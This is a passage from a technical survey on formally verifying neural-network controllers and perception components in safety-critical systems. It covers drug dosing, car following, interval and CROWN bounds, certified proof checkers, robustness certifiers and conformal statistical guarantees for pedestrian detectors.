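The crosswind car moves in jumps, once per time step. Real cars and patients' bodies change continuously, so a proof about them has to deal with differential equations.

Daggitt and colleagues carried out such a proof in Rocq for a medical device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network computes each dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Φ is the property that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit. ψ requires that the concentration when a dose is given, plus the peak that the new dose would cause by itself, stay within the limit. If the limit is 30 and the concentration is 20, the new dose may add at most 10 at its peak.

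The proof assumes that doses are far enough apart for each one to pass its peak before the next. The contribution of earlier doses can then only fall, so the total stays below the sum in ψ. Marabou verified the property for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, and the Rocq proof took about 1,200 lines. Daggitt and colleagues believe this proof is the first of its kind in a general-purpose proof assistant. The formal total includes only the doses that the network gives. Drug already in the blood at the start influences the first dose but does not count towards the limit, so the theorem is weaker than its description in words for a patient who starts with the drug in their blood.

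KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with differential equations. Its users often verify a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed without choosing among them. Suppose a car at position p must keep p above 0 and chooses a new velocity v at least every T seconds. The envelope allows any v for which p + Tv > 0. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, shows how to turn an envelope into a network property. In this example, the property is that whenever p > 0, the network outputs a v for which p + Tv > 0. The paper proves that if the envelope is safe for unlimited time, so is a network with this property. Daggitt and colleagues point out that people still combine the solver's result with the KeYmaera X proof on paper, whereas Vehicle carries the verified network property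 into the prover automatically.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied this method to a simulated car following another on a highway. Their envelope requires enough distance for the following car to stop in time even if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible and the follower's brakes are at their weakest. They proved that any controller that stays within the envelope avoids collisions on a trip of any length.

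The solver found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the trained network could choose a forbidden action. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. Emergency stops had been rare in training, so a second network was trained with many more of them. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car ahead, but the solver still found 11,059 regions where it could choose a forbidden action, and simulations from those regions produced thousands of crashes.

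The general statement was true, but ψ(N) was false for both networks, so the proof gave no assurance about either. However, the proof did supply the condition ψ, and checking it revealed a fault in the second network, which had passed ordinary testing.

Prebet and colleagues also found disagreements between the simulator and its written specification. For example, the action named "brake" could make the car accelerate. Some simulated crashes happened while the car was already braking fully, which their theorem rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused the ones they examined, and those crashes disappeared with finer steps.

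### When the sensor is a learned detector

In all these examples, the network receives measurements and decides what to do. A pedestrian detector comes earlier in the chain and produces the measurements. The crosswind theorem simply assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. If the car finds its position from camera images, this becomes a claim about a second network:

|detector(d) − p| ≤ 0.25 for every position p on the road and every image d that the camera could take there.

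A solver can check ψ because ψ refers only to the controller's inputs and outputs. The claim about the detector also refers to the car's real position, p, so the embedding gap applies to it.

Like the PVS file, the crosswind model cannot represent a missed detection, because its sensor returns exactly one number at every step. To cover a detector that can lose the lane markings for a few frames, the model would need a type that allows a missing reading, a rule for what the car then does, and a new proof.

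Detector errors also tend to persist, for example when a worn lane marking shifts every estimate to the left. The crosswind proof places no constraint between successive errors, so it has to cover the worst combination, in which the error jumps from +0.25 to −0.25. Errors enter the calculation as −2e₁ + e₀, which equals −e₁ − (e₁ − e₀). If an error can be as large as 0.5 but changes by at most 0.25 between readings, the sum is still 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3. The bound on the detector's error can therefore double from 0.25 to 0.5, provided that the solver can prove ψ for readings up to 3.5.

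#### Contracts sufficient for safety

The 0.25 bound is a simple perception contract, a relation M(s, ŝ) between the true state s and the reported state ŝ that is strong enough to guarantee Φ. It applies equally at every position, but other contracts can require accuracy only where the system needs it.

Consider a car that approaches a stationary pedestrian at 15 m/s and needs 15 metres to stop. Its detector reports a distance ten times a second. As soon as a report is 20 metres or less, the car brakes fully until it stands still. The car travels 1.5 metres between frames, so if it has not braked already, the camera takes exactly one frame at a true distance of more than 15 metres and at most 16.5. This contract is therefore sufficient:

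if 15 < s ≤ 16.5, then ŝ ≤ 20.

The detector can make large errors at 50 metres without violating the contract. A fixed error limit of 3.5 metres would also prevent the collision, but it would require the same accuracy at 80 metres as at 16. The contract does not limit false alarms, since a car that stops too early also avoids the pedestrian. A requirement against needless braking would add conditions for greater distances. A practical contract would also cover a longer stretch of road and tolerate a few missed detections, so that safety does not depend on a single frame.

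The contract can replace the detector in the general proof. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) stress in their survey, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, that this lets researchers use decades of earlier work on control systems, because the remaining problem has no learned components. Researchers still have to show from recorded data that the detector satisfies the contract.

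One case study in the survey is automated landing, in which a network estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway from camera images. The researchers started with a wide range of lighting conditions, built a contract from data collected in those conditions, and checked whether the aircraft would land safely if every estimate satisfied the contract. When the check failed, they narrowed the range and tried again, always keeping at least one condition in which the system was known to work. The procedure identified ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which landing was safe. In effect, it calculated part of the operational design domain (ODD), which engineers normally choose in advance.

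An algorithm can sometimes derive the contract. Another study in the survey models an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway and first lets the perception system return any estimate. An algorithm then works out which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. The result is the weakest possible assumption, meaning it admits every perception system that would be safe in that model. Engineers can extract simpler conditions from it to use as requirements when training the network.

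Both methods fit the contract to recorded images, so the detector's behaviour outside the recorded conditions remains uncertain. Mitra and colleagues warn that the resulting guarantees hold only within a narrow operational design domain (ODD). Most of the data come from simulators, because real-world images labelled with the true state are expensive to collect. Many of the methods also process each frame separately, so they cannot use the fact that some errors change slowly from one frame to the next.

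### How often papers state what they assume about perception

A paper that reports a safety guarantee should state its perception assumption, because so much depends on it. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and operational safety of cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls something physical. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and labelled each assumption with one or more subjects.

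| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The mathematical model | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as the environment and human behaviour | 19.0% |
| Physical behaviour, starting conditions and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than behind guarantees about performance or about whether a valid plan exists. This may be surprising, since a car can become unsafe by missing an obstacle. Assumptions about the properties of neural networks were also rare. Papers usually treated a network as one more mathematical function in the model.

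These percentages do not measure how many papers needed a perception assumption and failed to state one. Some of the systems have no camera or learned component. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms probably favoured papers on modelling and verification over papers on perception, and that their broad label for modelling assumptions may have included some assumptions about sensors. Authors may also have omitted assumptions for lack of space. The comparison between kinds of guarantee is more informative than the 8.5%, although it depends on the same labels.

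Some papers do state the assumption precisely. Li and colleagues cite one that proves a system safe despite lost sensor measurements, provided no more than k are missing from any m successive measurements. An engineer can test that condition against recorded data, unlike an unstated assumption that the sensor works.

Proof assistants help with part of this problem. Rocq, for example, has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can find ψ even if it is missing from the accompanying paper. But the list omits assumptions built into the definitions, such as the crosswind model's assumption that the sensor always returns a reading.

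Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state limits on noise, delay and missing data, as well as the minimum detection rate for the objects that matter to safety. They also ask for a short analysis of how the guarantee changes when perception gets worse. For the crosswind car, the rule that the controller's bound may be at most 2 − 3ε is an analysis of this kind. An engineer can use it to work out how accurate the controller must be for a given sensor, and which sensors are too poor for the proof to work with any controller.

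## Proving the assumed property from the network's weights

The controller in the crosswind proof is an opaque function, but engineers who have the trained network can analyze it directly. A network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so they can calculate bounds on its output for a whole set of inputs at once. This requires a small enough network, software that supports all its operations, and a numerical description of the input set, which is the hardest requirement to meet for camera images.

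### Bounds for a two-pixel network

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, give an example network that a person can work through by hand. Let its inputs x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of a left and a right pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each of its two hidden neurons calculates a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with 0, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit):

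h₁ = max(2x₁ + x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

y = 2h₂ − h₁

The output y is positive exactly when the right pixel is more than four times as bright as the left one. Suppose the requirement is that y always stays below 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives these bounds:

1. The sum 2x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 3, so h₁ does too.
2. The difference x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output y is therefore at most 2 × 1 − 0 = 2 and at least 2 × 0 − 3 = −3.

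An upper bound of 2 does not prove the requirement. The bound combines h₂ = 1, which needs a white right pixel, with h₁ = 0, which needs both pixels to be black. No image produces both values, but the intervals do not record that the two neurons share their inputs.

Solvers can tighten the bound by splitting the input range. If x₂ is at most 0.5, then h₂ is at most 0.5 and y is at most 1. If x₂ is at least 0.5, then h₁ is at least 0.5 and y is at most 1.5. Splitting the range of x₂ into n equal pieces gives an upper bound of 1 + 1/n, so three pieces are enough to prove the requirement.

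They can also split on a neuron, treating h₂ = 0 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁ as separate cases. In the first case, y = −h₁, which cannot be positive. In the second, y = 2(x₂ − x₁) − (2x₁ + x₂) = x₂ − 4x₁, which is at most 1. A single split gives the true maximum here, but in a large network every split can double the number of cases.

The CROWN method avoids cases by putting straight lines above and below each neuron. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(z, 0) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Putting that line in place of h₂ gives

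y ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1) − (2x₁ + x₂) = 1 − 3x₁ ≤ 1.

The x₂ terms cancel, which restores the connection that the intervals lost. The result is exact here, but in a deeper network each layer usually adds some slack.

### A property on the wrong scale

The crosswind property ψ is about sensor readings in metres, but the network receives each reading x rescaled to (x + 4)/8, which turns readings from −4 to 4 into inputs from 0 to 1. Call the rescaled current and previous readings u and v, and the network N. Substituting 8u − 4 and 8v − 4 for the readings turns ψ into

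2.75 < N(u, v) + 16u − 8v < 5.25 whenever u and v lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

Marabou has to prove this property, which is equivalent to ψ, although a road engineer would not recognise any of its numbers.

Suppose someone writes the query by hand and forgets the rescaling. The solver then has to prove that |N(u, v) + 2u − v| < 1.25 for u and v between −3.25 and 3.25. The network N(u, v) = v − 2u passes, because the expression is always 0. The solver's answer is correct, but this property doesn't keep the car on the road. The network steers towards the position where its input is 0, which is 4 metres to one side of the centre. With no wind and a perfect sensor, the car's position over the first five steps is 0, −0.5, −1.38, −2.47 and −3.62, and the road ends at −3.

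To rule out this mistake, the proof needs one more lemma, which states that if a network has the rescaled property, then the network combined with the rescaling has the property in metres. This is the part of the embedding gap that software can close. Daggitt and colleagues argue that existing tools are poorly suited to proving the lemma. Solvers cannot reason about arbitrary rescaling code, and users of a proof assistant would have to write out and reason about a property that may involve tens of thousands of inputs. Vehicle therefore lets the user write the property in metres and derives the solver's version by algebraically eliminating the physical variables.

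*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) also counts image resizing among these conversions. If software shrinks a camera frame by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, changing one camera pixel by 0.16 changes the corresponding pixel of the network's input by only 0.01. A tolerance stated for the camera frame therefore does not equal the tolerance at the network's input. Resizing follows a formula, but no formula turns a street into a camera frame, so Vehicle cannot remove the reference to a pedestrian from the property as it removes metres.

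### From a solver's answer to an axiom

Suppose the scale is right and the solver reports that ψ holds. Once ψ is an axiom in the proof assistant, the theorem about the car depends on several things the prover does not check.

One is the solver's own code. Komendantskaya notes that even solvers designed to settle every query have had bugs and rounding errors that an attacker could exploit. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show how serious this can be in a robustness certifier, a related kind of tool that decides whether a small change to an image could change a network's answer. They trained an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. The two changes cancel out, so the network was no more robust than before. A published certifier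 still reported that the network classified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images both correctly and robustly. For 8,682 of the images that the certifier had passed, Tobler and colleagues found a change within the permitted size that altered the answer. A separate bug made the certifier approve any output in which all the classes had equal scores.

The result also depends on Vehicle correctly translating the specification for the proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues prove on paper that one stage of this translation preserves the specification's meaning, assuming that the type checker and other parts of the compiler work correctly.

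The network in the car also has to be the one the solver examined. Vehicle's hash detects a replaced file, but the file may already differ from the program that engineers trained. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TORCHLEAN* that developers usually train a network in PyTorch and export it to the ONNX exchange format before they verify it. Some exporters record only the operations in one run, so they can miss a branch that the run did not take. A mistake in how the network pads the edges of an image can also survive export. The solver may then prove a statement about a slightly different network, and the hash will still match.

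Finally, most proofs use real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 equals 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 1. Errors this large are rare in a network, but a small one can matter when a property holds by a narrow margin. George and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard that used rounding errors to refute claims of robustness. Rounding can cause two problems that need separate fixes. It can make the solver return a wrong answer, and it can make the network in the car behave differently from the network in the proof.

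### Checking the solver's work

Verifying Marabou itself would be nearly infeasible because it is large and complicated. Desmartin and colleagues instead verified a much smaller program that checks Marabou's certificates.

To show that y never reaches 1.5 in the two-pixel network, suppose that it does, so that y − 1.5 is not negative. A certificate could then split on h₂ and, in each case, list quantities to add up.

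| Case | Quantities that cannot be negative | Quantity that equals 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ = 0 | h₁ and y − 1.5 | −h₁ − y | −1.5 |
| h₂ = x₂ − x₁ | 4x₁, 1 − x₂ and y − 1.5 | x₂ − 4x₁ − y | −0.5 |

A sum of quantities that are zero or positive cannot be negative, so both cases are impossible. Finding the right quantities and multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only addition and multiplication. The Farkas lemma guarantees that a suitable combination exists whenever a set of linear equations and inequalities has no solution. If a property is false, anyone can confirm this by running the network on the solver's counterexample.

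Marabou's existing certificate checker was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, and nobody had proved it correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, which calculates with exact numbers and can prove theorems about programs written in it. They proved that if the checker accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. The proof uses induction on the tree of cases. Where there are no further splits, the contradictory sum shows that the case has no solution. At a split, they had to prove that the two cases cover every possibility.

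Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of queries. One involved a network with 137 ReLU neurons that predicts collisions between vehicles, and the other a robot controller with 32. They excluded certificates of 5 megabytes or more, and the checker accepted all 456 that remained. Marabou took an average of 5.4 and 5.6 seconds respectively to solve a query from the two sets, and Imandra took 24.6 and 26.7 seconds to check the certificate. The unverified C++ checker averaged at most 0.03 seconds on either set. Desmartin and colleagues attribute some of the difference to exact arithmetic and some to slow data structures, which they could replace. They also had to switch off some of Marabou's optimisations, because the Farkas lemma does not directly justify them.

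With a checked certificate, users no longer have to trust Marabou's search or its rounding. They still have to trust that the query describes the right network and property, and that rounding errors in the car's network don't invalidate the property. Daggitt and colleagues hope to import certificates into Imandra together with Vehicle's specifications, which would make the solver's result a theorem there instead of an axiom.

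### Defining the network inside the prover

Brucker and Stell instead define the whole network, including its weights, in Isabelle/HOL. Because the weights are part of the definition, Isabelle can prove claims about ranges of inputs. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each meant to be 0 or 1. It calculates 2.27 − 4.73a − 4.61b, and the result should be positive only when both inputs are 0. If a and b are both between 0 and 0.2, the result is at least 2.27 − 0.2 × 9.34, or about 0.40. If either is at least 0.8 and neither is negative, the result is at most 2.27 − 0.8 × 4.61, or about −1.42. The network therefore gives the right answer whenever each input is within 0.2 of its intended value. This proof doesn't need a solver, a translated query or an axiom about the network.

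The method does not scale to detectors. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest networks verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, or a few thousand weights, while specialised solvers had handled networks with millions of neurons.

#### TorchLean

George and colleagues built TorchLean in Lean to keep the network inside the prover without proving everything by hand. The user writes a network in a style close to PyTorch, and TorchLean converts it to a graph of basic operations. The same graph is used for training, running and verifying the network, so no export step is needed between them. Each array's dimensions are part of its type, so Lean rejects a network that passes 63 numbers to a layer that takes 64.

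For interval arithmetic, TorchLean includes a theorem for each supported operation that if the input intervals contain the true inputs, the output interval contains the true output. By induction over the graph, the final interval contains the network's true output. TorchLean can also compute CROWN bounds, or take them from an outside solver and recompute them step by step.

George and colleagues tested this on a classifier for 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. It computes ten weighted sums of the 64 inputs, with no hidden layer. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified that 318 of these answers would stay the same if every input changed by up to 0.02. This is easy to establish without a hidden layer, because one digit's lead over another can change by at most 0.02 times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights.

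Networks with hidden layers were harder to verify. On 30 queries from a standard benchmark of handwritten digits, interval arithmetic in Lean proved none and CROWN in Lean proved six. An outside solver that also optimises the slopes of the lines proved 13, but such results count as trusted in TorchLean only after its checker has replayed them.

The runs that produced the six proofs used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot reason about. Their results therefore depend on running a program written in Lean and do not have the same status as a theorem that the kernel has checked. TorchLean also has an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, including rounding, that supports proofs, but it is very slow. One stage of designing a controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with that model.

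#### An existing controller as the specification

*Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) uses Marabou to establish facts about the network and Isabelle to handle the model of the surrounding software. In the case study, Attala replaces a Segway robot's conventional controller with a neural network and aims to prove that the new software's outputs never differ from the old software's by more than a constant ε.

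This method doesn't require anyone to invent ψ, because the old controller already defines the right behaviour. Proving that the robot stays upright still requires a separate argument that its balance tolerates errors of size ε. The method also requires a trusted controller that the network can imitate, and no hand-written pedestrian detector exists that could serve as the standard for a learned one.

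### A verified certifier for images

Tobler and colleagues wrote a robustness certifier, proved it correct in Dafny, and applied it to image classifiers. Dafny is a programming language with an automatic verifier. The programmer writes the conditions that each part of the program must meet, with intermediate steps where necessary, and the verifier proves that the code meets them.

The certifier first calculates L, an upper bound on how fast one class's lead over another can change as the image changes. If the lead is greater than L times ε, no change to the image of size ε or less can reverse the order of the two classes. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

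In the two-pixel network, the hidden layer can magnify a change by a factor of at most 2.30, and the output layer by at most 2.24. ReLU never magnifies a change, so L is 2.30 × 2.24, or about 5.15. When the left pixel is black and the right one white, y is 1, so y stays positive for any change smaller than 1/5.15, or about 0.19. The smallest change that actually brings y to 0 has size 0.24, so the certified bound is correct but slightly conservative.

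For large layers, software must approximate the magnification factor. The earlier certifier approached the true factor from below, so it could stop at a value that was too small and certify a non-robust answer. Tobler and colleagues chose a method that approaches it from above, so stopping early is safe. Their certifier also calculates with exact fractions, although they acknowledge that some rounding issues remain. The Dafny proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms.

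| Images | Hidden neurons | Permitted change ε | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,024 | 0.3 | About 95.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1,664 | 0.25 | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1,536 | 0.141 | 35.95% |

On the digits, the certifier approved 95.74% of the network's answers. Attacks found a harmful change for about 2.5% of the images, so at most about 97.5% of the answers are robust, and the certifier misses few of them. Calculating L took 20 minutes for the clothing network and hours for the photographs, but after that the certifier checks each answer in about 8 milliseconds.

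The weak result for photographs is mostly due to the network, which classified only 57.7% of them correctly because the certifier supports only fully connected layers without bias terms. The best result for photographs from an unverified certifier at the same ε is 78.1%, with more advanced networks.

The permitted changes are also tiny. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a change of 0.3 spread evenly over them alters each by about 1% of the brightness range. A change of 0.141 spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph alters each by about 0.25%, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. These guarantees are relevant to sensor noise and deliberate tampering, but fog changes an image far more than they allow.

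### Describing fog to a solver

Enlarging ε does not solve this problem. A set around one daytime photograph that is large enough to include the same road at night also includes a vast number of images that no camera could produce. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, September 2026) explains that bounds over such a set give no information about real driving conditions. The study uses a much narrower set.

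They rendered the same view of a road twice in the CARLA simulator, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and then blended the two images:

x(s) = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1.

The image is clear at s = 0, and the degradation is at full strength at s = 1. The solver therefore has only one unknown, s, instead of thousands of independent pixels. This approach requires two images from exactly the same camera position, which real drives do not provide.

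Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog. It produced images that resembled the simulator's fog reasonably well, but the network reacted to them much more strongly, so they abandoned the formula. They also left out rain, because the simulator draws it with random elements that a blend of two images cannot represent.

#### Networks and safety limit

The networks in this study turn a camera image directly into a steering command, without outputting object detections. Ghalan and colleagues trained two for a highway and two for a city road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network on clear images only and the other on images from all four conditions. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons, and the city networks have 50,944 and 101,888. They made the networks wide instead of deep because extra depth made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times looser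 for the same number of neurons.

The car is 2.16 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, which leaves 0.67 metres on each side. At the test speed of 20 miles per hour, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees takes the car to the edge of the lane in 1.85 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues used 0.84 degrees as the tolerance. They chose 1.85 seconds by looking at when cars began to leave their lane on the highway, so the highway results are not a fully independent test. They then used 1.85 seconds for the city road too.

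The researchers calculated bounds with CROWN, cutting the range of s into 16 pieces at each camera position. With only four pieces, one bound was 7% above the tolerance. They then averaged the steering error over all the positions on the route and certified a network if no choice of strengths could push the average past the tolerance. The study uses a solver but no proof assistant, and the link between steering error and lane departure is a short calculation on paper.

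#### Bounds compared with driving

On the highway, the bounds and the simulated drives agreed in all six cases with degraded images. The comparison is uninformative in clear conditions because the method measures error against the network's own steering on the clear image. On the city road, they agreed in four of six cases.

| Network trained on | Condition | Simulated driving on the city road | Certified |
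|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | Fog | Left the lane | No |
| Clear images | Night | Left the lane | No |
| Clear images | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| All four conditions | Fog | At most 0.59 m off centre | No |
| All four conditions | Night | At most 0.30 m off centre | No |
| All four conditions | Low sun | At most 0.67 m off centre | Yes |

The two disagreements arise because the bound lets the strength of the fog change freely from one position to the next, while the simulator applies one strength to the whole route. Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of changing strength that push the average error about 20% past the tolerance, though no single strength did so. The refusals were therefore not caused by loose bounds.

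More surprisingly, the error was often largest below full strength. For the city network trained on clear images, the average error in fog was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength but 1.01 times at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. An engineer who calculated the error only at full strength would have approved this network for both conditions.

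Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases, but the driving results do not fully support this. The cars left the lane on every lap in full-strength fog and low sun, where the calculated error was within the tolerance. A larger error at an intermediate strength cannot have caused those departures, so the safety criterion was probably incomplete. Averaging may be partly responsible. A steady error to the left on half the route and an equal error to the right on the other half average to zero, although either could take the car out of its lane. A drifting car also views the road from positions that the recorded images don't cover.

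The certified case with low sun raises a similar doubt. The car came within a centimetre of the limit. At night, a case the method did not certify, the car used less than half the available space with the same network. A bound on how much low sun changes the steering does not include the errors the network already makes in clear weather.

The researchers have not yet driven at the intermediate blend strengths, and a blend at half strength may not look like fog at half density. Ghalan and colleagues point out that trying ten strengths at each of the 133 positions on the city road would give 10¹³³ combinations, while the bound covers every strength in a few minutes. But the positions are about 14 metres apart, and the bound does not cover the road between them.

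Blending would be harder to use for a pedestrian detector. Fog varies in strength, so a single number describes it at least roughly. Pedestrians differ in clothes, posture and position on the road, and blending photographs of two pedestrians superimposes them instead of showing a third.

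## Statistical evidence for the step from data to operation

Nobody can describe every image of a pedestrian to a solver, but engineers can count how often the detector fails on a sample of such images and use that count to calculate an upper limit on how often it will fail on others. This limit is weaker than a proof because it permits some failures and has a small chance of being wrong. It also depends on how the engineers chose the sample.

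### Narrowing the premise to coverage

Axiom E1 in the PVS argument is true only if the training images include everything the car could meet, but the proof used it only to show that the enlarged box covers the real pedestrian. Restricted to that behaviour, the premise is

(∀d: Training(d) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), ground_truth(d))) → (∀d: ODD(d) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), ground_truth(d))).

In the restricted premise, the part before the middle arrow is the lemma E5, which Cheng and colleagues proved from the other axioms, and the part after it is the goal, G1. Because E5 is proved, and an implication whose first part is true has the same truth value as its second part, the restricted premise is true exactly when G1 is. Further deduction cannot establish G1, so someone has to find out whether the enlarged boxes cover pedestrians in images from the operational design domain (ODD) that are not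 in the training data.

No finite test can establish this for every image. Engineers can test a weaker claim, that the enlarged boxes rarely leave part of a pedestrian uncovered. Let p be the probability of such a failure in an image drawn at random from operation. The ODD then has to specify a distribution over images, because p depends on how often each kind occurs. A detector that fails on every wheelchair user makes G1 false, but its p can still be tiny if wheelchair users appear in few images.

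### No failures in 10,000 images

Suppose a company draws n images independently from operation, runs the finished detector on them and finds no failures. A detector with failure rate p succeeds on one image with probability 1 − p and on all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is greater than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability is less than δ. The company can therefore state, with confidence 1 − δ, that

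p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the failure rate is 3.0/10,000, or 0.0003. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the detector could fail in up to about 11 frames an hour on average. Lowering the limit to one frame an hour requires about 108,000 images without a failure. If the company finds one failure in its 10,000 images, the limit rises to about 0.00047, or 17 frames an hour.

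The 95% confidence means that a detector whose failure rate exceeds the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that this particular detector has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

Images without pedestrians count as successes because they contain nothing to cover. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 images contain a pedestrian, the limit for images with pedestrians is 0.003, ten times the limit for all images.

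With this test, the safety argument no longer depends on the training data. The test result replaces E2, the claim that the enlarged boxes cover the labels in the training images. E3, the claim that every label contains the whole pedestrian, must now hold for the test images.

### Which images count

The calculation is invalid if the company uses its training images, because it gives the chance of n successes only for a detector that was finished before the images were sampled. Engineers choose the enlargement factors to make the boxes cover the labels in the training images, so any detector that finds every labelled pedestrian in them will have no failures on those images, whatever its failure rate on the road.

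Repeated testing causes a similar problem. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a detector, each on 10,000 new images, and every version is slightly worse than the limit. Each has almost a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The company can correct for this by dividing δ by 20, which doubles the limit to 0.0006.

Consecutive video frames are not independent either. Ten thousand frames last less than 17 minutes and may show only 20 pedestrians, and detector errors tend to persist from frame to frame. In the extreme case, the detector covers each pedestrian in every frame or in none, so the company has only 20 independent observations and the limit is 3.0/20, or 0.15. The company could instead take each test image from a different drive, or count each encounter with a pedestrian as one observation.

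Persistent errors also affect what the limit means on the road, because p is the same whether failures are scattered or consecutive. Eleven failures an hour could be isolated frames, which tracking software might compensate for, or a run of frames in which the box leaves out part of the same person for more than a second.

### Setting the enlargement factors from fresh images

Cheng and colleagues' post-processor enlarges every box by the largest width and height factors that any training image required. If engineers measure these factors on n new images instead, they can calculate how often the factors will be too small. This method, called conformal prediction, uses only the ranking of the measurements.

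For each of n images, engineers record the largest width factor that any pedestrian in it requires. Suppose these images and a new one from the road are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new image is then no more likely than any other to require the largest factor, so it requires more than all the rest with probability at most 1/(n + 1). The same bound applies to the height factor, so the probability that at least one of the two factors is too small for the new image is at most 2/(n + 1).

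For 10,000 images, the upper bound on the probability of failure is about 0.0002. Cheng and colleagues' worked example has three boxes, and even if they came from three fresh images, the probability of failure could be as high as 2/4. Engineers can avoid doubling this bound by applying one factor to both width and height, but the boxes get larger. In the example, a factor of 1.9 for both would enlarge each box to 3.61 times its original area, compared with 2.28 times for separate factors.

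Engineers can get smaller boxes by accepting more failures. To keep the failure probability for one factor at or below α, they sort the n measurements from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For n = 999 and α = 0.01, this is the 990th, so the nine largest measurements do not affect the factor. If α is below 1/(n + 1), the position lies beyond the end of the list and the data do not support any finite factor.

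A missed pedestrian makes the required factor infinite. For a detector that misses 7% of pedestrians, as SMIRK's requirements allow, the method therefore cannot support a failure rate much below 7% on images of pedestrians.

The figure 1/(n + 1) is an average over both the new image and the samples that engineers might have drawn. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls such a guarantee "marginal" and distinguishes it from a guarantee for the sample actually obtained. An unlucky sample may contain no difficult images and give a factor that often fails. The zero-failure formula also limits this risk. Suppose a share x of all images requires more than a certain factor. The probability that the largest of n measurements stays at or below that factor is (1 − x)ⁿ, because none of the n images can come from that share. For one factor and 10,000 images, the failure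 rate is therefore at most 0.0001 on average over samples, and at most 0.0003 with 95% confidence.

#### When the road differs from the sample

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent sampling from one distribution, but it still fails if a company measures its factors in summer and the car drives in winter. The car's own behaviour can also change the images. Larger boxes may make it brake earlier and so see pedestrians from different distances than on the drives that supplied the sample.

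*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) considers an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Its conformal guarantee applies to new images from the same distribution as the calibration data, but the controller's choices affect which positions the aircraft reaches, so the images it sees in operation may therefore differ in distribution. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) studies ways to reweight old data to match a new controller. Reweighting requires an estimate of how much more or less common each situation has become, and it cannot supply situations missing from the old data.

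### Statistical limits inside a safety proof

The crosswind proof assumes that the sensor error never exceeds 0.25. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) replaces such an assumption with a probabilistic one. It proves that if the perception errors stay within their limits throughout a trip with probability at least 1 − α, the system stays within its calculated range of states with at least the same probability. An automatic tool calculates that range from the physics and the controller, treating the limits as certain, so the only uncertainty is whether the perception errors stay within them.

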